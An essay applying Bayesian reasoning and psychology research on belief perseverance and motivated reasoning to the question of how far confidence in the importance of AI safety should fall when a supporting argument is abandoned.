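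Defenders reply that a general argument can reasonably come first, as long as people then think carefully about what might go wrong and how to prevent it. If a specific argument convinced them, they should work on the problem it describes. The critics mostly accept this, so the remaining question is whether people actually do that careful thinking. They must be free to conclude that they should work on something other than alignment, or that AI is important but there is little they can do about it.

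By 2023 Garfinkel had a specific reason to favor safety work. He could describe how it might prevent a catastrophe, though he called his account speculative. That reason doesn't automatically apply to a donor who cares about AI mainly because it threatens democracy. Before funding alignment research, the donor would need some reason to think that it protects democracy, or that preventing accidents deserves the money more.

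## How far confidence should fall when an argument is replaced

When Garfinkel stopped believing much of the classic argument, his credence in an existential accident fell about tenfold. Ngo's confidence in the importance of AI safety fell only slightly, and Wei Dai doubted that the field's revisions were evidence against it at all. We can use probability theory to work out how much confidence someone should lose if they relied on an unsound argument, though not to determine whether the argument is sound.

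### Two rules of probability

Bayes' rule tells us how to revise a credence when we get new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a credence of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. We multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\neg H)}$$

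Here H is the claim, ¬H is its denial, and E is the evidence.

The numbers in this example are invented. You start with a credence of 10% in the AI-first conclusion, then find a good argument for it, argument A. You had a 60% chance of finding an argument that good if the conclusion is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Your odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a credence of 40%.

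Counting possible worlds shows why this works. Out of 1,000 worlds, the conclusion is true in 100, and you find the argument in 60 of those. It is false in the other 900, and you find the argument in 90 of those. Once you have found it, you are in one of 150 worlds, and the conclusion is true in 60 of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same general procedure, in which you drop the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scale up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor.

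The worlds also illustrate conservation of expected evidence. You find no good argument in 850 of them, and the conclusion is true in only 40 of those, or about 5%. If we average 40% and 5%, weighting each by how likely you are to end up there, we get the 10% you started with. In symbols,

$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid\neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

Yudkowsky named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, where he applied it to the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee criticized in 1631. Courts treated a wicked life as proof of an accused woman's guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. The two can't both be evidence of guilt. Likewise, if finding a good argument for the AI-first conclusion makes you more confident in it, learning that the argument was bad must make you less confident.

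### The missing dip

Suppose someone finds a fatal flaw in argument A. You lose the factor of 6, and your credence falls from 40% back to 10%. A year later you find argument B, which is independent of A and also has a likelihood ratio of 6, so your credence returns to 40%.

If you had held both arguments from the start, your odds would have been 36:9, a credence of 80%, and losing A would have lowered it to 40%. Your credence stays the same only if you found B just as A failed, or if A had never affected it.

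| Your situation | Before A fails | After A fails | Once you have B |
|---|---|---|---|
| You find B a year later | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| You held A and B all along | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| You find B just as A fails | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| You relied only on B all along | 40% | 40% | 40% |

We should therefore look for cases where someone gives up an argument without losing confidence. That person should be able to say what they learned at the time, or explain why the argument had never mattered to them.

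Wei Dai points out that early writers already had many of the "new" reasons. If those writers relied on the old and new reasons together, they did not need to search for replacements when the classic argument weakened, but they should still have become less confident.

The fall can be hard to see in percentages. Someone who is 99% confident and gives up an argument with a likelihood ratio of 6 falls only to about 94%. Confidence should fall less if the argument is in doubt but not refuted. Someone who gives A an even chance of being sound, and would be 40% confident if it is and 10% confident if it isn't, should be 25% confident.

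The fall in confidence can also be larger than the example suggests. *updating on bad arguments* imagines someone who gives a 10% chance that the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was intelligent. A sensible friend disagrees and offers an argument that turns out to be irrelevant. The person should now be below 10%, because they had a reasonable chance of hearing a good argument and didn't. The drop should be greater if the friend is the world expert on the subject.

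One reader objected that it matters whether the 10% credence already reflected the friend's disagreement. If it didn't, learning of the disagreement should first have raised the credence, and hearing the bad argument might only bring it back down. The author agreed that the order matters but thought the person should still end up below 10%, provided they already knew that some smart people disagreed.

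In our example, losing A might therefore leave your confidence at 5%, as if you had looked for a good argument and found none. Argument B would then raise it to only about 23%. Whether 5% or 10% is the better figure depends on what A was. If A was just the first argument you came across, its failure is weak evidence about the others. The case for 5% is stronger if A was the best argument that clever people had produced in a decade.

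### If someone went looking for B

So far we have assumed that you happened to find B. But people who have lost an argument for something they believe may search until they find another. Suppose they would find something persuasive with probability 0.9 if the conclusion is true and 0.6 if it is false. Their success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so it should raise your confidence from 10% to about 14%, not to 40%. If they search and find nothing, your confidence should fall to about 3%.

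Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, explains this with a jury that has heard only the prosecution. The jurors knew that the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts, so if those facts are no worse than they expected, they have no reason yet to think the defendant is guilty, even though the case sounds fairly strong. For the same reason, reading a creationist book isn't a reliable way to get evidence against evolution. If its facts are less impressive than you expected, you should finish it more confident in evolution. Salow adds that people tend to allow too little for this kind of selection, so one-sided reading may still change what they believe.

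It also helps to know how long the search took. Salow imagines someone tossing a coin that is either fair or biased towards heads until heads outnumber tails. This is bound to happen eventually, but if it takes 99 tosses to get 50 heads and 49 tails, the result favors a fair coin. A listener likewise needs to know how many arguments someone tried and dropped before presenting argument B, but the speaker may not mention them.

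The discount shouldn't apply to every newer argument for the AI-first conclusion. Christiano described gradual loss of control in 2014, four years before he and AI Impacts published their criticisms of the sudden leap, so he can't have come up with it to replace the argument they criticized.

### Trust in the people who offer B

Most people can't check every step of an argument about advanced AI, so they rely partly on the judgment of those who endorse it. If the people who endorse a replacement argument also endorsed the original, the original's failure is a reason to trust them less about the replacement.

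Suppose you think the odds are 10 to 1 that an expert is careful rather than an enthusiast. A careful expert would endorse an argument like B with probability 0.6 if the conclusion is true and 0.05 if it is false. An enthusiast would endorse it with probability 0.6 either way. Averaged over the two possibilities, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 6. Then you learn that the expert had endorsed A despite its flaw, which you think a careful expert would be ten times less likely to do than an enthusiast. The odds that the expert is careful are now even. The endorsement of B now has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8, and raises your confidence in the conclusion from 10% to 17%.

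According to Econlib, when a brilliant friend defends a claim you find absurd, the friend's belief is some evidence for it. The friend's arguments should persuade you further only if they are better than you would have expected from someone so brilliant.

### When A and B overlap

If two arguments share a premise, we can't multiply their ratios, because that would count the premise twice. Suppose A and B both rest on the premise that humans may lose control to more capable systems. This premise has a ratio of 3, and the rest of each argument has a ratio of 2. Either argument alone still takes you from 10% to 40%, but together they have a ratio of 12 (3 × 2 × 2) instead of 36 (6 × 6), which takes you to 57% instead of 80%.

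If A then fails because of a part that B doesn't share, perhaps the sudden leap, you keep the shared part. The confidence of someone who had only A would fall to 25%, and B would bring it back to 40%. We should therefore expect confidence to dip less when a person's old and new arguments share a core. If the shared part fails, though, A and B may both fail, and the person's confidence could return to 10%.

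In the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, David Moss agreed that it is concerning when someone's reason turns out to be weak and they switch to another. But he thought many of Ngo's six arguments were so similar that a person could reasonably move between them while clarifying their own view. He added that several could hold at once, since a powerful agent might be dangerous in more than one way. Ngo agreed that the change wasn't too concerning, but replied that some shifts didn't fit Moss's description, such as newer researchers' doubts about an intelligence explosion.

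In a later discussion, Ngo suggested to Wei Dai that people give undeveloped arguments too much credence because of a halo effect from the few that somebody has worked out in detail. He asked whether Wei Dai's many arguments were still compelling if Yudkowsky was wrong about intelligence explosions and Christiano was wrong about influence-seeking agents. Wei Dai said he had written many of them with that situation in mind, and Ngo withdrew the question. The question is worth asking of any replacement argument, because one that seems convincing only alongside the original argument should be rejected if the original fails.

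### Does expected revision count as evidence?

Wei Dai argued that revision is evidence against a field only if there is more of it than we would expect in an important field. Ngo replied in the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* that the expected amount "is not a special point".

To apply Bayes' rule, we need to know how likely a given amount of revision is if the field is important and how likely it is if the field isn't. Wei Dai's test uses only the first of these. Suppose our credence that a field is important starts at 40%, and half of important fields go through moderate revision. If only 30% of unimportant fields do, seeing moderate revision should raise our credence to 53%. If 70% do, it should lower our credence to 32%. So Wei Dai was right that revision doesn't necessarily count against a field's importance, and Ngo was right that we can't tell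 whether it does just by comparing it with what we would expect from an important field.

Ngo had also come to think less of the original arguments. Expecting some arguments to fail doesn't cancel the loss of confidence when they do. Suppose argument A leaves you 40% confident in a conclusion, but you think there is a one-in-five chance that someone will find a fatal flaw in the argument. If a flaw would lower your confidence to 10%, then learning that there is no flaw must raise it to 47.5%, since the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to be 40%. When the flaw turns up, your confidence still falls to 10%, but it falls from 40% and not 47.5% because you had already allowed for the possibility of a flaw.

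But the same calculation also supports a better version of Wei Dai's argument. Every time an argument survives a search for flaws, your confidence should rise a little. With these numbers, about six similar and independent arguments would have to survive for every one that fails to keep your credence steady. So a field could lose some arguments without becoming less confident overall, if people had tested the others just as hard.

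Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Ngo meant only people who, like him, had been surprised by the amount of revision. Wei Dai had thought Ngo also meant people who hadn't yet taken the revisions into account, such as someone who left the field early and came back. Whether those people should lose confidence depends on the two probabilities above.

### Changes you can see coming

Conservation of expected evidence also applies to future changes in confidence. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, Carlsmith corrects a common misunderstanding of the rule by pointing out that you can often predict which way your credence will move. If you are 99% sure that a candidate won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you should be 99% sure that your confidence is about to rise. But you shouldn't expect it to rise on average, because the likely small rise is offset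 by a 1% chance that it will drop to zero.

So you should never give more than a 1-in-x chance that your credence will grow x times. If you thought it more than 50% likely that your credence would double, the average of your future credences would be higher than your present one, even if your credence fell to zero otherwise. In our example, going from 10% to 40% is a fourfold rise, so you shouldn't have given it more than a 25% chance. The actual chance of finding A was 15%.

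Carlsmith thought he had broken the rule himself. The 5% estimate in his 2021 report assumed a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by 2070, so it implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems arrived. He soon realized that he would be more frightened than that if he saw one. Since he already thought they would probably arrive, he should have been more worried from the start, and he more than doubled his estimate.

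Some people can reasonably expect to become more worried, within limits. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign a mile downstream that says so. You are therefore 80% confident that you will see no sign there, in which case your estimate of the risk will rise to 10%. If it rises to 50% instead, you must have learned something else or made a mistake earlier.

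We can use the same reasoning to check for a missing dip by asking people in advance what credence they would have if their main argument failed. If they say 10%, but stay at 40% when it fails, they should explain why. Saying that someone will surely find a better argument isn't enough. In the search example, there is a 63% chance that the search will succeed and leave you at 14%, and a 37% chance that it will fail and leave you at 3%. The weighted average is 10%, so your credence should be 10% until you know the result.

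Carlsmith also warns against keeping an old estimate just to seem consistent. If you realize it was badly wrong, you should say "oops" and move to a better one. So your confidence can legitimately not fall when A fails, because you might look at the question again and decide that your original 10% was far too low. But someone protecting the conclusion could give the same explanation.

People's estimates are also unstable. Carlsmith says he can't see how things will go well on some days, while on others the argument for disaster sounds "pretty specific". Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If someone's credence varies that much from day to day, two estimates made a year apart won't reliably show whether there was a dip.

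### Arguments nobody had thought of

An ideal reasoner in standard Bayesian theory would never show this dip. The theory assumes that a person already knows all the logical consequences of what they believe, so they would have seen the flaw in A and the force of B from the beginning. Real people discover arguments over time. Garber thought the assumption was absurd. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, he wrote that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress.

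Garber was answering a puzzle from the philosopher Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If you are already certain of a fact, its probability is 1 whether or not the theory is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the fact can't raise your confidence in the theory. Garber answered that Einstein had learned something new, namely that his theory implied the fact.

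This lets people learn from arguments as well as from observations. But Garber made an exception for a theory built specifically to account for a known fact. If the person who built it knew from the start that it would account for the fact, they shouldn't become more confident in the theory when it does. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) similarly warns that people who fit a theory to old evidence may overestimate how probable the theory made that evidence. Someone who builds argument B to support the AI-first conclusion could overestimate the argument's likelihood ratio in much the same way.

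Philosophers still disagree about how to solve the puzzle. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's can't work and that ordinary Bayesian theory already has an answer. *Logical Induction* (2016) develops a theory of reasoners who learn logical facts gradually and get better at spotting patterns in data they have already seen. The theory solves the puzzle only in a weak sense, because a full solution would also have to explain how to come up with new theories.

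So the ratio of 6 in our example is a judgment about how often arguments that good turn up for true claims and for false ones. We can't calculate it from the argument. We can be fairly sure that losing an argument we relied on should lower our confidence, but much less sure by how much.

Your original 10% may also have left out dangers you hadn't thought of. Someone who had never considered that whole economies might drift out of human control had formed no view of how likely that was. When they read *Gradual Disempowerment*, they might reasonably decide that they should have started higher, and if they read it around the time A failed, their credence might not dip. To be even-handed, they would also have to look for ways things could go well that they had never considered. If they think up only new dangers, they could bias themselves without misreading any evidence. Salow argues that nobody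 can knowingly bias the evidence they gather, but he leaves open whether people can knowingly bias themselves without gathering evidence, by choosing what to think about.

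## Whether a pattern of revision can reveal a motive

When psychologists have withdrawn the evidence for people's beliefs in experiments, confidence has often fallen much less than it should. But it is hard to infer a motive from this, because some of the people who kept their beliefs had no reason to want them to be true.

### When the evidence goes and the belief stays

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave 60 of their 70 Stanford students case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not. Some students read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices on a written test, and others read that he preferred cautious ones. The students then explained in writing the relationship they had found. Afterwards the researchers told 40 of them that the evidence was fictitious, that other students had received evidence of the opposite relationship,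 and that nobody running the experiment knew which was true.

The students mostly went on believing what they had read, whether they had read that risk-takers succeed or the opposite. Their beliefs weakened slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 62 students, tested whether writing an explanation helped the beliefs survive. Each student estimated the percentage of risky choices that successful firefighters would make and the percentage that unsuccessful ones would make, and the researchers took the difference. Among students who never learned that the cases were fictitious, the two groups' average differences were 111 points apart. Among those who did learn it, the gap was still 74 points if they had written an explanation beforehand and 54 points if they hadn't. The effect of explaining could have been chance on this measure alone, but it was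 significant when the researchers combined all three measures.

The researchers thought an explanation could remain convincing without the evidence that prompted it. A student who has worked out that a good firefighter must brave danger to save people still finds this plausible even without the case studies. One student who had seen the evidence for risk-taking warned the researchers that it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

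Anderson and colleagues thought that keeping a belief in this way can sometimes be reasonable. Even bad evidence can draw our attention to a real mechanism or remind us of good evidence we had neglected. They also thought it can be sensible to be suspicious of challenges to a theory that already has support from several sources.

We can tell that something went wrong by comparing the groups. The cases each student read were assigned at random, and the true relationship can't be both more positive and more negative than students would otherwise have thought. If we had only one student's record, we would see someone who lost their evidence, offered another plausible reason and kept their conclusion, and we couldn't tell whether that was a mistake.

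The students also had no obvious stake in what makes a good firefighter. A missing dip can therefore be a real error without being a motivated one. Someone who has spent years explaining how a disaster might happen could find it hard to stop believing it will, even if they would be delighted to learn that it won't.

### Reasons people hold but don't give

People may be more attached to their moral judgments than to theories about firefighters. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then showed them reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. Opposing reasons made people somewhat more likely to switch, but most kept their original choice whatever they read.

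This could be stubbornness, but people may also have considered the opposing reasons before they chose. Moral views do change, though not always because of arguments. Rehren (2020) found that changes in people's moral judgments over time were hard to explain by the reasons they had considered. But Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that teaching people philosophy did change their views.

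The best-known evidence that people can hold a conclusion without any reasons comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In 2000 he and two colleagues interviewed 31 students about a story in which a brother and sister decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, never do it again and feel closer afterwards. At first 20% of the students said this was OK. An interviewer then answered their objections by pointing out that the story ruled out harm, and by the end 32% said it was OK. Many of the others said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding".

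Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons all along. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the siblings' relationship wouldn't suffer. These students had read that nobody came to harm, but their average rating was 25.

The researchers then ran a version of Haidt's interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. None of those who heard the counterargument changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 looked dumbfounded, because they endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. But none of the 21 believed that the siblings could avoid bad consequences. Most of those the interviewer questioned about this inconsistency said that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

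In their last study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reasons for disapproving. They excluded anyone who doubted that the act was harmless or thought that breaking a moral norm could be wrong without causing harm. Fourteen students remained, and four of them had disapproved of the siblings. After interviews, only one of the four still disapproved and couldn't resolve the inconsistency.

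People who stop giving a reason may still believe it, and people who seem to have run out of reasons may have some they haven't mentioned. This matters when judging writers' beliefs by their published arguments, because a writer may drop an argument because it persuades nobody but still rely on it in private.

However, some students may have sincerely held their unstated reasons but derived them from their conclusion. Royzman and colleagues accept that people often infer harm from wrongness, so these students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they already thought the act was wrong.

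### How honest distrust looks from outside

People who reject a report that contradicts their views may be protecting those views, or they may honestly think the report is unreliable. Both explanations predict the same behavior, which *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) calls the observational equivalence problem.

Bayes' rule can lead people to put more trust in evidence that agrees with what they already believe. Suppose a study is equally likely to come from a careful laboratory, which gets the right answer 90% of the time, or a careless one, which gets it 50% of the time. The study reports that some claim is true. If you previously thought the claim had a 10% chance of being true, you should now think there is a 26% chance that the laboratory is careful. Someone who thought the claim had a 90% chance of being true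 should put that chance at 62%. Neither of you needs to have wanted a particular answer, but each could easily accuse the other of trusting only the studies they like.

The same problem arises when people move away from the position a message recommends, which looks even more like stubbornness. In one experiment that Druckman and McGrath discuss, Republicans read one of eight messages in which a former congressman called for more government action on climate change. None of the messages increased their support for action, and three reduced it. The readers may have been resisting an unwelcome message, but it can also make sense to move away from a speaker's recommendation if you think the speaker is knowledgeable and wants the opposite of what you want.

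Whether someone reaches the right answer doesn't reveal their motive either. People of all political views become more convinced of climate change on unusually warm days. They are moving towards the scientific consensus, but for a poor reason, and probably not because they want to believe in it. Someone can also reason honestly from misleading sources and reach a badly wrong conclusion.

Experiments don't automatically solve the problem. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticizes two standard designs. In one, everyone reads the same description of a study's methods, but some people are told it reached a conclusion they like and others that it reached one they dislike. In the other, everyone gets the same information, but researchers vary which political party endorses it. Both designs change what people would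 like to believe about the information, but they also change how credible it seems to someone reasoning honestly. In the laboratory example, someone who gives the claim a 10% chance of being true should give the study a 26% chance of being reliable if it supports the claim and a 62% chance if it contradicts it. A researcher who saw only this difference might mistake it for bias.

Druckman and McGrath conclude that most of the evidence on how people reason about climate change can't distinguish motivated reasoning from honest reasoning, not that motivated reasoning is rare. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) similarly argues that earlier research on politics in general doesn't justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable.

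### Two experiments that can tell the difference

If you had thought the claim in the laboratory example was exactly 50% likely to be true, you would have learned nothing about the laboratory from either result. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) designed an experiment that puts every participant in this position.

He asked Americans questions with numerical answers, including one about the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each person gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came either from "True News", which is always right, or from "Fake News", which is always wrong, and participants had to estimate the chance that it came from True News.

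Participants had just said that the true answer was equally likely to be higher or lower than their guess, so neither a "higher" nor a "lower" message gave them reason to trust its source more. It didn't matter how extreme their guess was, what they had read before or which experts they trusted, because the guess already reflected all of that. If Republicans trust "higher" more than "lower" on the murder rate under a Democratic president, and Democrats do the reverse, something other than the evidence must be affecting their trust.

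Thaler analyzed the answers of 987 people. On political topics, they thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't. Their trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, was between those two levels. The effect was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and a second experiment a year later confirmed the main results. Participants had a reason to be accurate, because good estimates improved their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

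They even trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics. Thaler argues that this happened because their guesses were already wrong in the direction they favored. True messages therefore tended to be unwelcome, while false messages put the answer even further in the direction they liked.

This is good evidence that motives affect what people believe, but the method is hard to use outside an experiment. It requires questions with checkable answers and messages designed to be uninformative, and nobody can now send such messages to people who changed their arguments years ago. It also finds a difference between groups and relies on an assumption about what each group wants to believe.

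In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information. They used the fact that the order in which a Bayesian learns things shouldn't affect their final beliefs. If you learn which side you are on before you see the evidence, and this changes how you read it, your final beliefs will differ from those of someone who saw the evidence first.

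In the first experiment, participants learned which party's politicians supported a proposal either before or after they were given a reason for or against it. Their own party's support heavily influenced them, but the order made no difference. They may simply have treated the endorsement as useful information.

In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the evidence, those who argued for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. The gap was nearly 12% among people who knew their side before reading the evidence, as the clever arguer does in Yudkowsky's parable.

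Sides were assigned at random, so the effect did not depend on an earlier loyalty or a career to protect. Knowing that they would have to argue a case was enough to bias participants. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend more time arguing. If so, it would help to know when someone began to argue publicly for a conclusion, as well as when they first believed it. An order effect does not prove a motive, since people also tend to remember what they see first and last, but the contrast between the two experiments makes memory a less likely explanation here.

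### How much a belief should move

Economists have also developed a way to test a series of credences without knowing what evidence the person saw. Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) starts from the idea that someone who changes their mind a lot should, on average, be learning a lot.

They measure movement by squaring each change in credence and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by multiplying the credence by one minus itself, which gives 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If $\pi_t$ is the credence at time $t$, a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty:

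$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\right]=E\left[\pi_0(1-\pi_0)-\pi_T(1-\pi_T)\right]$$

For example, suppose you are about to see two coin tosses and want to know whether both will land heads. Your credence starts at 1/4, so your uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, your credence drops to zero and stays there, so your movement is 1/16. If it is heads, your credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to either zero or one, so your movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so your average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in your uncertainty from 3/16 to zero.

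The rule follows from conservation of expected evidence. For a single change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, some algebra shows that the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

$$(2\pi-1)(\pi-\pi')$$

For a Bayesian, the average of $\pi-\pi'$ is zero, so the whole expression averages zero too.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' credences moved about 20% more than they should have. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found a far bigger discrepancy in what Americans expected to earn, with average movement more than five times the average reduction in uncertainty. But neither result shows that people believed what they wanted to, because forgetting old evidence or overreacting to news also produces too much movement.

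The test can miss a fixed conclusion. A credence that stays at 40% for ten years passes because its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both zero, and therefore equal. The test can't distinguish someone who received no relevant evidence from someone who received a great deal and ignored it.

It also misses every error that starts from a credence of exactly 50%, because $2\pi-1$ is then zero. If a thousand people all moved from 50% to 75% regardless of what they read, the test would detect no error, even though the change was predictable.

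The person who does lose confidence and then regains it looks worse by this measure. Going from 40% to 10% and back gives a movement of 0.09 + 0.09, or 0.18, with no overall reduction in uncertainty. One such round trip is still unremarkable, because a Bayesian who starts at 40% should expect a total movement of 0.24 by the time they learn the answer. Augenblick and Rabin derive a cutoff for a single series, by which the total would have to exceed about 2.64, or fifteen round trips, before we could reject honest updating with 95% confidence.

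They briefly mention a variation that would suit our question better. If we know which credence someone is motivated to return to, we can check whether their credence tends to rise when it is below that figure and fall when it is above. This could detect a person whose replacement arguments always restore the same level of confidence. But we would need many dated credences, and we would have to choose the figure before looking at them, since almost any series seems to return to some figure.

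### Why uneven scrutiny can be reasonable

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends the habit of scrutinizing evidence against one's view more closely than evidence for it, which many people regard as a clear sign of bias. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group found more faults in the study it disagreed with, and the groups' views ended up further apart.

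Kelly's defense starts from the fact that evidence supports a conclusion less strongly once we know of another good explanation for it. People who look harder at a study that challenges their view are more likely to find such an explanation, perhaps that murder rates were already falling for some other reason. They would be wrong to ignore it once they found it, and it isn't irrational for them to give the study less weight, because they now know more about it than people who only skimmed it.

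They may have had a good reason to look harder at that study. Nobody has time to check everything, and it often makes sense to check what doesn't fit. A physicist who gets a result that contradicts a well-tested theory looks for a loose cable before giving up the theory, but might not look for one if the theory had predicted the result.

I think this defends the belief better than the habit. Suppose there are ten studies on each side, and half of all studies have a serious flaw that close reading would reveal. If you read only the opposing studies closely, you will discard five of them and seem to be left with ten studies against five. But you should expect about five of the ten supporting studies to be flawed as well. It is reasonable to spend your time on opposing evidence, as long as you don't count the unchecked evidence as if it had passed the same check.

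It is also hard to say how much extra scrutiny of opposing arguments is too much. A person who started with good evidence for their view can justify checking challenges to it carefully. After years of doing so, they will have found many flaws in the other side's arguments, which may make them even more confident that the next challenge is flawed. To judge whether their scrutiny was excessive, we would need to know how good their original evidence was as well as how they treated what came later.

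### Shifts you can predict and still defend

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that rational people can violate conservation of expected evidence if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it leaves them reasonably unsure what they ought to conclude from it.

His main example is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin and then shows you a string of letters with gaps. If the coin landed heads, you can fill the gaps to make a word, as F?O?ER makes "flower", and if it landed tails, you can't. You have a few seconds to look. If you find a word, you know the coin landed heads. If you don't, you should lean towards tails, but it isn't clear how far, because there may be a word you should have seen.

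Suppose you find half of the words that are there. If you knew this, your credence in heads should drop from 50% to 33% whenever you find nothing, and your average credence would stay at 50%. But if you don't know what to make of finding nothing, you might drop only to 45%. You find a word a quarter of the time and go to 100%, so your average credence is now about 59%. You could have predicted that looking for a word would, on average, make you more confident in heads. Even so, you will be more accurate on average than if you hadn't looked.

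Dorst shows that a series of steps like this can predictably drive people apart, even if each step should make them more accurate. People who look for words drift towards believing the coin landed on whichever side produces them. He supports this with an experiment based on such puzzles.

Looking for a flaw in an argument is a similar kind of search. If you find one, you know the argument is flawed, but if you don't, you may have missed it. So people who search mainly for flaws in arguments against their view could become more confident in that view without misjudging any single argument. The same applies to people who search for a new argument after losing an old one. Success is obvious, but failure could mean either that there is no good argument or that they need to keep looking.

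If Dorst is right, a predictable shift in belief does not prove irrationality, let alone a motive. That would also weaken tests such as Augenblick and Rabin's, which assume that rational people's beliefs never shift predictably.

But this defense weakens with practice, because people can learn how often they miss what is there, which makes a failed search less ambiguous. Someone who has solved hundreds of these puzzles has little excuse for stopping at 45%. The defense is also weaker for someone who knows that searching in only one direction makes them drift and still does it, since they could look for flaws in their own arguments or ask an opponent to.

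### Signs to look for, and the records they require

A sign is useful only if it is more common among people protecting a conclusion than among people who are learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people protecting a conclusion show no drop in confidence when they lose an argument, and 60% of honest learners don't either. If we thought there was a 30% chance that someone was protecting their conclusion, seeing no drop should raise our estimate only to about 36%.

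Several signs of a motive would be stronger evidence together if they were independent, but they often aren't. Someone who honestly starts out very confident will tend to check evidence against their view more closely, lose little confidence when one argument fails, and struggle to think of anything that would change their mind. All three signs might therefore come from one strong opinion rather than a motive.

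A pattern of revision is hardest to explain innocently when someone reads both good and bad news as support for the same conclusion, as the courts did in Yudkowsky's example of the witch trials. But this can be reasonable when the two pieces of news aren't true opposites. A doctor who suspects a serious infection may take either a high temperature or an unusually low one as support, as long as a normal temperature would count against it. So before accusing someone of reasoning to a fixed conclusion, we should ask whether any result would have lowered their confidence.

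Refusing to say in advance what would change one's mind is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems. People can't describe an argument that nobody has thought of yet, and a belief that rests on many small pieces of evidence may not depend on any one of them. But people can usually say which of their current arguments matter most.

Lewis's checks compare people who met the ideas in different orders and count who moves between camps. They can help with most of these signs because they don't require us to know what anyone was thinking. For the same reason, the records in the table include what groups believed as well as what individuals said.

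| Sign | Could learning produce it too? | Record needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No dip in confidence when an argument fails | Yes. The person may have relied on other reasons, learned something new at the same time, or decided that their earlier credence was too low. | Dated credences from before and after the failure, with the reasons the person was relying on at each date |
| Replacements that always arrive on time | Yes. The person may have held the "new" arguments for years, or the same discovery may have exposed the old flaw and suggested a better argument. | The date on which each person first accepted each argument, and a list of the arguments they tried and dropped |
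| Uneven scrutiny | Yes. It makes sense to check a surprising result more closely than an expected one. | How closely the person checked each side, and how reviewers rate the same evidence when they don't know which side it supports |
| Good and bad news both read as support | Rarely. The two pieces of news must not be true opposites, and some other result must count against the conclusion. | Predictions, written before the news, of how each possible result would change the person's credence |
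| Agreement only among the already committed | Yes. A good argument also turns listeners into supporters, and unpersuaded people may leave. | The views of a whole group before and after they hear the arguments, including those who lose interest |
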